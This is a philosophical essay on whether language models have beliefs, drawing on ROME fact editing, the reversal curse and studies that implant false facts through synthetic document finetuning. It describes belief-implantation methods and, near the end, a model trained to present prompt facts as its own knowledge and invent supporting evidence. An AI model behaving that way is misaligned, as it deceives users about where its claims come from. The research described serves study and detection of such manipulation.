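This difference shows up in how people learn and forget. A speaker who has a state for each word should understand Fa the first time they hear it if they have already heard a and F in other sentences. If illness destroys the state for a, they should lose all ten sentences containing that name. If it also destroys the state for F, they should lose 19 sentences in total, because Fa belongs to both groups of ten. Someone who had memorised the list could lose any one sentence and keep the other 99.

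Davies realised that patterns of loss could mislead. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), a blog post, describes his example of a speaker who stores the meanings of 100 sentences separately in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells. Two kinds of nutrient keep the cells working, and when a supply fails, the speaker forgets a group of sentences that share a word. The pattern of loss is the same as if the speaker had a state for each word, but it results from how the nutrients are supplied and has nothing to do with what the cells store.

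Davies therefore added a test based on revision. Suppose the speaker learns from one sentence that "a" refers to Jim rather than John. If a single state for "a" helps to cause the speaker's responses to all ten sentences containing the name, correcting that state should correct all ten responses. In the grid, correcting one cell would leave the speaker still taking the other nine sentences to be about John.

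Revision can also distinguish theories that differ much less. A rival to the 21-axiom theory has only 20 axioms because it builds the combining rule into the axiom for each predicate. Davies asked in the title of his 1987 paper whether this "5% difference" could matter. It could if speakers discovered, say, that joining a predicate to a name means that the thing named used to have the property. Someone with a separate combining rule could change all 100 meanings with one revision, whereas someone with the rule built into each predicate would need ten.

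The blog post expresses doubt that the revision test escapes the original problem, since someone might invent a grid that also imitates the right pattern of revision. Such a grid is possible, but it would have to respond to one sentence's new meaning by making the appropriate changes to nine others. It is much less clear than in the nutrient example that such a mechanism would lack tacit knowledge of what *a* refers to.

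As Heal (1994) states the resulting view, a person tacitly knows a theory if, for each of its propositions, a separate element inside the person helps cause the relevant conclusions, and the causal relations among these elements match the logical relations within the theory. The dispositions remain central because the elements produce them. But the view excludes systems that merely conform to a theory, including Block's lookup table, which has a separate entry for every conversation.

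### Davies's three constraints

Davies asked whether neural networks could have tacit knowledge in this sense. Budding explains Davies's constraints with an imaginary network that completes sentences about tourist attractions. It outputs "Paris" for "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to" and "Berlin" for "The Brandenburg Gate is located in".

Davies's constraint of semantic description requires the network's inputs and outputs to represent something. He did not specify what counts as representing something, but city names and sentences about landmarks seem to qualify. An observer can then group the inputs by what they are about, putting all prompts about the Eiffel Tower's location in one group, however they are worded.

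The main constraint, causal systematicity, requires the network's internal processing to match this grouping. Some component must be what Davies called a "causal common factor" for all the Eiffel Tower prompts, and another for all the Brandenburg Gate prompts. A network that had memorised each prompt separately could give the same answers without meeting this constraint. An experimenter could tell the two networks apart by intervening on them, because changing the common factor for the Eiffel Tower prompts would change every answer about the tower's location, while changing one memorised connection would change only one answer.

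Davies used "syntactic structure" to mean a physical property of the inputs, not their grammar. The inputs in a group must share a physical property that determines how the network processes them. For example, one unit might become active whenever the prompt mentions the Eiffel Tower. Without such a property, Davies thought, nothing would ensure that all these prompts reached the common factor.

He doubted that neural networks could meet this last constraint if they used distributed representations, in which a pattern across many units stands for a word and each unit takes part in many patterns. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky had pointed out that such patterns vary with context, so the pattern for "coffee" in "a cup of coffee" differs from the one in "drinking coffee". If no single property is common to all inputs about coffee, different processes may handle them. Davies concluded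 that these networks would lack causal systematicity, and so would not tacitly know the rules that their outputs fit. Similarly, on Smolensky's own account, as *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (1990) describes it, a theory made of rules captures an idealised part of what a network does, but the network's behaviour does not result from tacit knowledge of those rules.

Davies's conclusion puts distributed networks in the same category as lookup tables. *Knowledge of Rules, Causal Systematicity, and the Language of Thought* (1998) describes this as counterintuitive and revises Davies's criterion to try to avoid it. The result is odd because a network that handles "coffee" slightly differently in each context may still use most of the same weights every time, whereas a table's entries are independent of one another.

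### Budding's argument about transformers

Budding accepts the constraints of semantic description and causal systematicity but thinks Davies's version of syntactic structure is too strict. She considers transformers, the kind of network behind most current language models. A transformer converts words into lists of numbers called embeddings. Each list can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with a very large number of dimensions, where words with similar meanings are usually close together.

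Budding proposes that it is enough for the network to place prompts about the Eiffel Tower near one another and therefore process them in the same way, even if the prompts share no identical property. Her weaker constraint still gets similar inputs to the same common factor, which is what Davies wanted the original constraint to do.

Budding's proposal is sensible, but closeness comes in degrees, and the Louvre is presumably also close to the Eiffel Tower in this space. We cannot tell from the space alone where one common factor ends and another begins. Her argument therefore depends on evidence that transformers are causally systematic, and she relies mainly on one experiment for that evidence.

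### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT*, changed single facts in two language models, GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion weights) and GPT-J (6 billion), both small by 2026 standards. Before making any changes, they used a method called causal tracing to look for where a model recalls a fact.

The researcher runs the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and records every activation. The next run adds random noise to the numbers for "Space Needle", so the model can no longer identify the subject. In an example from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), who re-examined the method in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, this reduced the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The researcher then repeats the noisy run many times, each time restoring the original activations at a different place, and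 calculates:

effect = P(Seattle, with noise and restored activations) − P(Seattle, with noise only)

A large effect means that the restored activations carry information the model can use to produce the right answer. Across 1,000 factual statements, Meng and colleagues found large effects just before the output, unsurprisingly, but also in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name, well before the model had to produce an answer. Further tests indicated that the important components there were the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the parts of each layer that process each token separately.

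Meng and colleagues hypothesized that these MLPs work as a memory. The activations entering an MLP's final grid of weights, W, act as a "key" k that identifies the subject. Multiplying the key by the weights gives a "value" v, which contains things the model has learned about that subject:

W k ≈ v

To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, they needed a key for the Eiffel Tower and a new value. The key varied with the words before the name, which is the same kind of variation that worried Davies. They dealt with it by generating about 50 short random texts, putting the name at the end of each and averaging the resulting keys to get k\*. They then searched for a value v\* that would make the model complete the prompt with "Rome" while changing as little as possible its idea of what kind of thing the Eiffel Tower is. Finally, they replaced W with a new grid Ŵ:

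Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, so that Ŵk\* = v\*

Here C summarises the keys that ordinary text produces, which helps the edit avoid disturbing other memories, and Λ is a list of numbers chosen to give the new value. The added grid is a rank-one matrix, meaning the product of one column and one row, so Meng and colleagues named the method Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME.

The edited GPT-J did much more than complete the original sentence differently. Asked how to get from Berlin to the Eiffel Tower, it recommended a train to Rome. It also placed the tower opposite the Vatican. To test such changes systematically, Meng and colleagues collected 21,919 false statements, along with paraphrases and prompts about similar subjects that the edit should leave alone. After the Eiffel Tower moved to Rome, for example, the Louvre was supposed to stay in Paris. The results for 2,000 edits to GPT-J were as follows:

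| | New answer favoured on original prompt | New answer favoured on paraphrases | Correct answer favoured for similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| Ordinary further training | 100.0% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

Ordinary training on the false statement also changed the model's answers to the paraphrases, but it made the model give the new answer for most of the similar subjects too. ROME changed the answers to the paraphrases and left those for the similar subjects almost as they were. Budding points out that changing a causal common factor should have roughly this effect. The success of an averaged key also supports her weaker version of syntactic structure, because the prompts did not need to produce identical keys for one edit to affect them all.

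However, Meng and colleagues found that the edits work in only one direction. The model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. If there is a common factor, it covers prompts that start from the landmark and not every way of asking about the same fact. What the model tacitly knows may therefore be narrower than the proposition that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. It may be closer to a rule for completing text that has already mentioned the Eiffel Tower. (Whether such edits spread to facts that follow from the new one is a further question about inference.)

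### Whether the fact was where the edit worked

Meng and colleagues treated the editing results as confirmation that they had found where the model stores facts. Their edits worked best, on average, in the same middle layers where they had measured large effects using causal tracing. Hase and colleagues tested whether this match also holds for individual facts. If a layer's weights store a particular fact, editing that fact should work better in that layer than in one whose weights do not store it.

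They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew and edited each at nine different layers. Causal tracing located many of these facts outside layers 4 to 9, where researchers usually made their edits. Yet at every layer they tried except the last, ROME achieved on average more than 96 per cent of the largest possible increase in the new answer's probability. At layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, edits worked slightly less well for facts with larger tracing effects there (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, there was almost no relationship.

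The layer that Hase and colleagues chose to edit accounted for 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the causal tracing result increased this only to 94.8 per cent. They then tried four other kinds of edit, including erasing a fact. The tracing result was most strongly related to success for an edit designed to resemble causal tracing closely, but even then the choice of layer predicted success much better.

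Researchers have continued to use ROME without relying on its account of where facts are located. *CounterMoral* (2026), which edits moral judgements, applied it to GPT-2 XL at a preset layer and skipped causal tracing. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied it to several weight matrices in Mamba, which is not a transformer. That paper notes that ROME starts from the observation that any linear transformation, including multiplication by any weight matrix, can be treated as a key-value memory. A successful edit therefore does not show that the weights worked as a memory for that fact before the edit.

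Budding acknowledges that causal tracing may not reliably locate common factors, and suggests that they could be spread over several layers. But successful edits are also unreliable evidence of where a common factor is. Suppose every driver going to Paris crosses the same bridge. A new sign on the bridge could send them all to Lyon, but this would not show that anything on the bridge had been directing them to Paris. Similarly, ROME may override a fact that the network recalls elsewhere.

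The edited network's answers about Rome do have a common cause, because the experimenters made a single change that produced the new answer across many different wordings. So a transformer can be causally systematic about a fact, contrary to what Davies's argument would suggest. Different prompts about the Eiffel Tower also seem to share some of the same processing, as the drivers share the bridge. But it is still uncertain whether the original answers about Paris had a common cause specific to that fact. A better test would follow Evans more closely by damaging parts of an unedited network and checking whether it lost all its answers about the tower's location together while keeping its other answers.

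There are also reasons to doubt that common factors are neatly separate. Budding notes that editing a fact did not always change the model's responses to paraphrases and sometimes affected other facts, and that the same units in a network often take part in many unrelated processes. She calls the evidence for tacit knowledge preliminary, and it concerns an early model.

### Dispositionalism or representationalism

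Evans's view looks like dispositionalism with an added condition on the categorical basis. Miller (1997), in *Tacit Knowledge*, calls it "dispositionalist". Lewis's definition of a disposition also includes an underlying property that helps cause the manifestation, but it allows each of a system's dispositions to have a different underlying property. Evans requires the same state to help cause all the responses that a rule covers.

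Schwitzgebel would presumably reject this requirement for belief. He would say that Trina and Jordan had the same belief even if only Trina's dispositions had a common cause. But he can accept much of Evans's evidence as part of the pattern of dispositions. A person who believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris is disposed to change both their travel plans and their answer to a quiz question on learning that it has moved to Rome. Someone who had to learn each consequence separately would lack some of the cognitive dispositions that go with the belief. He and Evans would then disagree only about systems that learn, reason and revise in the same way but have different inner causes. A superficialist would treat the effects of brain damage as evidence about the basis of a belief, since being disposed to forget ten sentences together after a stroke is hardly part of believing that John is bald.

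Representationalists can point out that Davies's own version is closer to their view. He argued that if thought is causally systematic, thoughts must have syntactic properties, which would support a language of thought. *Knowledge of Rules, Causal Systematicity, and the Language of Thought* replies that his notion of a syntactic property is too weak to support this conclusion. Budding's version, which requires only closeness, supports it even less. Neither Davies nor Budding requires the common factor itself to have a meaning, so it could be a group of weights with no part that stands for the Eiffel Tower or for Paris. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would not count that as a belief, because they require a structured representation. Someone who counts any state as a representation if it carries information and helps to drive behaviour could count it as one.

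Wright's objection to Evans resembles Ramsey's complaint about tacit representation. A theorist could keep the list of 100 meanings and add a separate claim about causes, for instance that one state in the brain is involved in understanding every sentence containing the name *a*. This would explain the same patterns of learning and loss without saying that the speaker knows anything about what *a* refers to. According to the 2020 blog post, Miller answers that a theory that must produce the right meanings to be acceptable is a theory of meaning.

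Miller defends the theory's subject matter, but Wright's objection still shows that being a cause does not give the common cause its content. The state counts as tacit knowledge that a refers to John because of the judgements it produces. If it had produced judgements about Harry, it would have been tacit knowledge about Harry. The dispositions determine which rule the system might know, and the common cause determines whether the system knows it or only conforms to it. The view is therefore a form of dispositionalism with a causal condition, although, as in representationalism, what happens inside the system matters.

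The intermediate view was not originally a theory of belief, however. Evans denied that tacit knowledge of a rule of language is a belief, because it is used only for speaking and understanding the language. Wright gives the example of a rat that avoids a food that has made it ill. A person who believes that a food is poisonous may avoid it, warn their family, or give it to an enemy, depending on what they want. The rat only avoids the food, so saying that it believes the food is poisonous adds nothing to saying that it is disposed to avoid it. This would be true even if the rat's avoidance had a common cause, as it easily could.

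A theory of belief based on the intermediate view should therefore require both the dispositionalist's pattern of dispositions and a common cause for them. This would answer the complaint that dispositionalists leave it a coincidence that so many dispositions fitting one proposition occur together. The edited GPT-J is a modest example, since one change affected both its travel advice and its description of the tower's surroundings.

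The drawback is that a network might have the whole pattern of dispositions for believing that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and still fail the condition, because the weights responsible were too entangled with those for other facts to count as a separate common factor. The 1998 paper allows for such a case. It connects its revised criterion with the idea that one categorical basis can underlie several dispositions, and suggests that a rule might be psychologically real without being a cause in its own right. Anyone who accepts this suggestion gives up Heal's requirement of a separate element for each proposition, and has less reason to deny that Jordan believes what Trina does.

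## Whether dispositions can account for systematic inference

Anyone who can think that the tiger sees the mouse can also think that the mouse sees the tiger. Philosophers call this systematicity, and representationalists use it to argue that beliefs are more than patterns of dispositions.

### The tiger and the mouse

Fodor explains systematicity with the language of thought. The thought that the tiger sees the mouse and the thought that the mouse sees the tiger contain the same mental symbols in a different order, so a person who can build one has everything needed to build the other. In general, whoever can think a thought of the form aRb, where R is a relation, can also think bRa.

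This concerns what people are able to think, not what they believe, since someone who believes that the tiger sees the mouse may well deny that the mouse sees the tiger. But beliefs also lead to further beliefs in systematic ways. A zoo visitor who believes that tigers are striped, and learns that the animal behind a wall is a tiger, will conclude that it is striped. The same belief about tigers could combine with many other premises. If beliefs are mental sentences with shared symbols, a few general rules can operate on all of them.

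Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that dispositionalists have no comparable explanation. A dispositionalist can say that people who are disposed to have the first thought about the tiger are also disposed to have the second, but this only restates what needs explaining, since a list of dispositions could just as coherently include one without the other. They also ask what the parts of a disposition would be and how such parts could combine into new thoughts.

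This is a good objection to the view that psychology only lists dispositions. But systematicity doesn't obviously require mental sentences. On the intermediate view, reusable inner states, one for each word, can explain simple cases, such as how Evans's speakers understand new combinations of familiar words.

Relations are harder, because the same three states would be active in the thought that the tiger sees another animal and the thought that the other animal sees the tiger. Something else has to distinguish the two. Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn raised this problem for neural networks in 1988. A transformer can deal with it by using information about word order, so the sentences expressing the two thoughts produce different activations. That doesn't settle whether those activations amount to a mental sentence.

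### An inference from an unseen premise

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also cite an experiment on modus ponens, the inference from "if A then B" and "A" to "B". *Deduction without awareness* (Reverberi, Pischedda and colleagues, 2012) tested whether people make this inference without meaning to.

Students read a sentence such as "if there is a 3 then there is an 8". A digit then flashed for 50 milliseconds between two strings of random characters, which hid it so well that nobody reported noticing it. Finally, the students saw another digit and had to judge whether it was odd or even, a task that didn't require them to reason about the sentence.

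When the hidden digit was 3 and the final digit was 8, the 41 students in the analysis responded about 21 milliseconds faster than when the hidden digit was unrelated to the sentence. They seemed to have concluded that there was an 8 without knowing that they had seen a 3. A hidden 8 did not reliably speed up responses to a 3, so the students had not simply linked the two numbers. There was also no reliable effect when the sentence contained "or" instead of "if", or when it contained "not".

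In a second experiment, the researchers told students to look for the hidden character. The students distinguished digits from letters with 56 per cent accuracy, slightly better than chance, so some may have glimpsed it. In a third experiment, the effect appeared even in people who could not detect anything about the hidden premise.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum conclude that the mind applies rules of logic to thoughts because of their structure. The experiment supports this for modus ponens, since the word "if" and the order of the numbers both mattered. It gives less support to a general mental logic. Reverberi and colleagues had expected that if modus ponens was automatic, the inference from "A or B" and "not A" to "B" would be too, but they found no such effect for that inference, for spatial relations, or for sentences with "all". The sentences described digits on an imaginary blackboard,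 and the students had to remember them for only a few seconds. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how people process a sentence they have in mind than about what their standing beliefs consist of.

A dispositionalist might say that reading "if there is a 3 then there is an 8" gives someone a temporary disposition to go from 3 to 8. Ryle similarly treated "if" statements as "inference tickets" that entitle their holders to move from one claim to another. But this does not explain why that sentence produces the disposition when "there is a 3 or there is an 8" does not. To explain the difference, we have to say that readers register the sentence's structure.

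But representationalists need dispositions too. In an 1895 story by Lewis Carroll, a tortoise accepts "A" and "if A then B" but refuses to accept "B". Achilles asks it to accept a further premise, that if both of these are true then B is true. The tortoise accepts this too but still refuses to accept "B". Achilles can go on adding premises forever without reaching the conclusion. At some point a reasoner must simply be disposed to move from premises to a conclusion, and another stored sentence can't replace that disposition. So an explanation of inference needs both structured premises and dispositions to process them according to their structure.

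### Defining belief and explaining it

The dispositionalist's main reply is that a theory of what belief is does not have to explain why believers are systematic. For comparison, a good swimmer is someone who can swim well. People who can swim backstroke fast can usually swim front crawl fast too, and physiologists can explain this by the muscles and lungs that both strokes use. The definition of "good swimmer" does not have to include that explanation.

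Schwitzgebel can therefore accept everything representationalists say about why people reason systematically. In a 2022 blog post, also titled *Dispositionalism vs Representationalism*, he allows that a stored representation with the content "there's beer in the fridge" might explain why someone acts and reacts as they do. He would still say that the person has the belief in virtue of the dispositions, not the representation.

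Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think this concedes the argument, because they hold that we should take belief to be whatever best explains its central features. People once recognised water by its look and taste. After chemists discovered that H₂O explained these properties, people took water to be H₂O, and most would now say that a different liquid with the same look and taste was not water. Similarly, if structured representations explain how beliefs combine in inference, beliefs are structured representations.

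But a scientific discovery does not always change what a word applies to in this way. Mineralogists found that the stones called jade were two different minerals, and jewellers kept calling both jade. Belief might be like water if all believers turned out to have the same kind of internal structure. It would be more like jade if humans, aliens and machines reasoned equally well by different means, since people would still want a word for what all three have in common.

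Schwitzgebel partly accepts this. He told a reader in a reply under the 2022 post that if Mandelbaum's account of the mind's architecture were exactly right, scientists would have a stronger reason to use "belief" for the representations. His argument that the word is more useful on his account would then be weaker, though perhaps not defeated. This is more cautious than his 2016 promise to abandon dispositionalism.

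The argument from systematicity also has a weakness as an argument about belief, because all thought is systematic. Anyone who can imagine, hope or fear that the tiger sees the mouse can imagine, hope or fear that the mouse sees the tiger. Reusable symbols may explain this, but they do not explain what makes a thought a belief rather than a daydream. People also draw conclusions from things they are only supposing, but when they believe the premises, they go on to believe the conclusion and act on it. Representationalists attribute this difference to the causal role of the representation, while dispositionalists describe much the same difference in terms of the person's dispositions.

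In the same post, Schwitzgebel poses a dilemma for representationalists. They might say that a system stores a representation whenever it has the dispositions of a believer, but then they are dispositionalists who use misleading language. Or they might require a specific architecture, but then they run a greater risk of being wrong about how minds work. Systematicity suggests a position between these, that a thinker has reusable parts which each contribute to many thoughts. This claim is stronger than a list of dispositions but weaker than the claim that the mind stores sentences, and researchers can test it.

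Representationalists are therefore right that systematicity needs explaining and that dispositionalism does not explain it. But they have not shown that the explanation must be part of the definition of belief. A dispositionalist can hold that believing is having the right pattern of dispositions, and that people have this pattern because they have structured representations, or at least reusable inner causes. The two sides would then disagree only about a thinker with all the right dispositions but no such internal structure, such as Block's lookup table, which nobody could build.

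Both sides agree that a believer draws inferences, and Schwitzgebel includes drawing them in the stereotype for a belief. So if the facts in a network's weights did not support inferences, the network would be a poor candidate for belief on either view.

### Facts learned in one direction

In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported a failure of this kind, which they called the reversal curse. They trained models on statements about invented people, for example that Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*. When asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, the models were no more likely to give Hawthorne's name than a random one. GPT-4, then a leading model, had a similar problem with real people. It correctly answered questions such as "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" 79 per cent of the time, but questions such as "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" only 33 per cent of the time.

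People often summarise the curse as learning "A is B" without learning "B is A". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that this shorthand is misleading, because swapping two names does not always produce a statement that follows. From "the tiger sees the mouse" it does not follow that the mouse sees the tiger. A fair test has to use the inverse relation:

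A R B, therefore B R⁻¹ A

If R is "is the composer of", then R⁻¹ is "is a work by". The two statements about Hawthorne describe the same fact, so a person who understood one could normally answer a question about the other.

The models Berglund and colleagues tested could also do this when the original statement was in the prompt, but they had difficulty with facts that training had put into their weights. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) traces the problem to the order in which models learn to predict words. In its controlled experiments, models that failed on reversed questions had still learned how inverse relations work. Training on facts in both orders made accuracy nearly the same in both directions. The paper also cites evidence that the problem is smaller in diffusion language models, which do not have to produce text from left to right. *Breaking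 the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proposes a remedy for models that do have to produce text in that order.

The curse therefore results from particular kinds of training and is not a fixed limit on neural networks. It should also matter less for well-known facts, which writers state in both orders ("Paris is the capital of France" and "the capital of France is Paris").

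A dispositionalist would say that a model with the reversal curse has only part of the pattern of dispositions for believing that Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. Schwitzgebel discusses a somewhat similar human case. Joe knows that his fridge is full of Budweiser but doesn't think that Budweiser is a type of beer, so it is unclear whether he believes that there is beer in his fridge. Joe is missing a separate fact, but the model seems to lack no further information, so its failure is harder to excuse.

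The curse is compatible with the weights storing a structured record of the fact, with both names in it, because the network might be able to find that record only when it starts from one of the names. Similarly, each record in a printed telephone directory contains a name and a number, but the directory is almost useless for finding out whose number you have, because it is sorted by name. If the network does store facts this way, structured representations do not guarantee systematic inference, because a thinker also needs suitable ways of finding and using them.

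The intermediate view describes these models most precisely. Their answers to questions that begin with Hawthorne may have a common cause, but nothing connects that cause to their answers to questions that begin with the piece. Meng and colleagues found the same pattern when they edited facts, as the edits worked in only one direction. However, the precision of this description is not evidence that belief requires a common cause, and the reversal curse does not favour any of the three views as an account of belief.

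### Two-step questions

Many inferences need two facts. In 2024 Mikita Balesni, Tomasz Korbak and Owain Evans trained models on pairs of invented facts, such as whom a person had married and where the spouse was born. They then asked for the birthplace of the person's spouse. The models could work out the answer if they wrote down the spouse's name first. When the models had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance if they had learned the two facts from separate documents, but much better if both facts were in the same document or in the prompt.

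In a 2025 revision of the paper, the researchers reported that models could answer immediately when one fact was invented and the other came from their original training. So the models could combine some pairs of facts in their weights without writing anything down, but not every pair.

Another 2024 study, by Eden Biran and colleagues, suggests why. To answer such a question in one pass, a model has to identify the spouse before it can recall the spouse's birthplace, and it goes through its layers only once for each token. By the time it has identified the spouse, it may have passed the layers that would have supplied the birthplace. The researchers copied activations from a later layer back to an earlier one and let the model continue from there. This corrected many of the wrong answers. (Researchers at Anthropic have since traced a successful two-step answer through the inside of a model.)

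The copying experiment gives representationalists some support, because the activations apparently identified a person in a form that other parts of the network could use, as a reusable symbol should. The failures are harder for them to explain. If the weights held both facts as mental sentences and general rules could operate on all such sentences, it should not matter whether the facts came from the same document. A representationalist could reply that stored beliefs have to be recalled before they can interact, and that writing down the spouse's name lets the model recall them.

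Dispositionalists can count written reasoning as part of the pattern of dispositions, just as they would for a person who worked out the answer aloud. But on Schwitzgebel's conditions for belief*, a believer should commonly draw obvious conclusions that matter to what it is about to say. A model that needs an extra step to combine two simple facts is further from meeting this condition than one that doesn't.

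The results are most awkward for the intermediate view. Each of two invented facts might have its own common cause. But Heal requires the causal relations to match the logical ones, and they do not match if the two causes fail to work together when the facts jointly imply something. The network may then tacitly know each fact without tacitly knowing a theory that contains both.

### Whether a changed fact spreads

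Researchers can also edit one fact in a model and test whether its answers about related facts change. GPT-J's travel advice did change after an edit that placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but later tests were less encouraging. Roi Cohen and colleagues (2023) made thousands of edits and checked for what they called ripple effects. For example, an edit that gives someone a new father should also give them new siblings. The editing methods they tried mostly failed to make such changes consistently. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better.

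Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader test in *Believe It or Not*. They asked whether a model can come to believe a false fact or only learns to repeat it, and they proposed three measures of what they call belief depth. Generality is whether the model uses the fact in tasks and reasoning only indirectly related to it. Robustness is whether the model keeps to the fact when it examines its own answers or someone argues against it. Internal representation is whether the model's activations for the false fact resemble those for facts it learned in its original training.

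Slocum and colleagues compared three ways of implanting a false fact. The first was prompting. They had another model write 20 persuasive sets of instructions and used the best one. The second was AlphaEdit, a more recent method than ROME for editing particular weights. The third was synthetic document finetuning (SDF), in which a language model writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat the false fact as true, and researchers train the target model on them as if they were ordinary text. For each fact, they used 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

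For most of the tests, they implanted one fact at a time into Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. There were 24 false facts of four kinds:

- **Egregious:** gravity follows an inverse cube law.
- **Subtle:** Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air.
- **Before the model's knowledge cutoff:** the golfer Dustin Johnson refused to join LIV Golf in 2022.
- **After the cutoff:** Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025.

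The last two kinds differ because the model's original training data could contradict a false claim about 2022 but not one about events after the data ended.

The overall results were as follows:

| | Used in related tasks | Survives challenges | Looks true to an ordinary probe | Looks true to a stricter probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Mostly | Often not | Mostly | Rarely |
| AlphaEdit | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |
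| SDF | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly | Only the most plausible facts |

#### Generality

One of the false facts was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Slocum and colleagues asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial kitchens, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out. None of these requests mentioned the false temperature. Another model judged whether each response fitted the false fact better than the true one.

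After prompting or SDF, the model usually relied on the false fact, although egregious facts had less influence on practical tasks. Some effects were quite remote from the fact itself. For example, a model that had learned the false law of gravity changed its estimate of the chance of finding planets around other stars. AlphaEdit often implanted one aspect of a fact without the rest. This may be partly because it edits simple links between a subject and an object, whereas these facts came with detailed background stories. However, using more edits for each claim did not reliably help.

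The test has two limitations. The judge left out ambiguous responses, so the results cover only responses that clearly favoured one fact. The model also already leaned towards many of the false claims about recent events before any training, because the true events had been surprising.

Slocum and colleagues kept the number of training documents at 40,000 but varied how many kinds there were. A model trained only on paraphrases of a single description answered direct questions about as well as one trained on varied documents, but it used the fact much less in indirect reasoning. This is the most informative result for a dispositionalist because it shows that a model can be disposed to state a fact without having the wider pattern of dispositions, and that more varied documents can supply more of that pattern.

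Representationalists can say that the varied documents connected a representation of the fact to more of the model's other representations. On the intermediate view, the documents might have produced either a common cause for many different responses or many separate causes. Slocum and colleagues did not test whether removing the fact from one place would change all these responses together. They did find that they could implant a fact with a very small change to each weight matrix they trained, of the same rank-one form that ROME uses, if they trained for ten times as long. This makes a separate cause for every response less plausible, though the change may still have been spread over many parts of the network.

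#### Robustness

To test robustness, Slocum and colleagues told the model that it had recently learned something false and should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the error in a passage that contained the implanted fact, and had a second model argue against the fact over four turns. Prompted models often gave up the fact, while SDF models mostly kept to it, with some trying to persuade the opposing model.

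Longer reasoning made little difference. The researchers encouraged Qwen3-32B, a model designed to reason before it answers, to think critically about each of six implanted facts for up to 1,200 tokens, and it rarely rejected them. A model that they only told to pretend the fact was true answered direct questions well but stopped affirming the fact under scrutiny, so the SDF models were probably doing more than pretending.

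These results support step 3 of the four-step argument, the claim that networks can have enough of the pattern of dispositions to count as believing. The SDF models met Schwitzgebel's requirement of stability better than the prompted models. But stability against good arguments is ambiguous evidence of belief, because someone who believes that cakes bake at 450°F ought to reconsider on hearing strong evidence against it. A model that never reconsidered would be stable but would lack a disposition that most people associate with belief.

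The main exceptions were the egregious facts. After SDF, one model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it. As with Ben and the bridge, a dispositionalist would call this in-between belief, while a representationalist might say that the model had stored the new law without losing the old one. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* is closer to the dispositionalist view, since it describes language models as having a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs.

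The more plausible a false fact was to the original model, the better SDF tended to work. A measure based on the probability the model assigned to the false answer before training accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation in most of the results. This is what one would expect if new facts had to fit in with old ones, since people also find it easier to accept a claim that fits what they already believe.

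#### Internal representation

Slocum and colleagues trained linear probes on ordinary true and false statements, then applied them to the implanted facts. After prompting or SDF, the probes usually classified the false fact as true and the true one as false, except when the false fact was egregious.

They then tried a stricter test with a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones, and added 20 more facts that they did not implant. They trained probes on statements about 59 of these 60 subjects and tested them on the remaining one. This tests whether any single direction in the activations separates implanted falsehoods from truths. The probes could usually tell them apart, but with SDF they missed all of the false facts about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it.

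A probe's success does not show that the model disbelieved the fact. Slocum and colleagues examined one of the stricter probes and found that it responded partly to signs of hypothetical situations and partly to how normal a statement seemed. The artificial documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages, so the probe may have detected that style.

This part of the study bears most directly on representationalism. The prompted models passed the ordinary probe test even though they often abandoned the false fact under pressure. So a representation that a probe classifies as true does not always play the full causal role of a belief. Because representationalists require that role, they cannot rely on such probes alone.

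### A model that believes its prompt

SDF normally requires a new round of training for each fact. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to use a single round to train a model to believe any fact placed in a marked section of its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with the relevant fact in the marked section each time, and then tested it on facts it had never seen.

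A response counted as a success only if the model acted on the fact and did not mention the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the success rate rose from 9 per cent for the original model to 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after training on 10,000. The original model often accepted a fact but nearly always named its source. The trained model treated the fact as prior knowledge and invented supporting evidence. When challenged, it still gave up a false fact more easily than a model that had learned that fact through SDF.

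Further training to stop the model mentioning the prompt improved the results, but Sutradhar and Roger warn that training a model to do well on a measure makes the measure less trustworthy. So they also translated some of the model's activations into words. When the original model had a false fact in its prompt, words such as "false" and "wrong" often appeared in the translation. With the trained model, these words were about as rare for false facts as for true ones.

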